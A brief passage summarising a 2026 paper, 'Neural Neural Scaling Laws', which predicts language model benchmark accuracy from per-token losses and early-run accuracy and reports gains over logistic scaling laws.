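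Researchers may also be losing information by averaging the loss over all tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy early in a run. Across 66 tasks, the network was 44 percent better at predicting accuracy than logistic scaling laws, which use the average loss. In 76.6 percent of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two model configurations would finish with the higher score.
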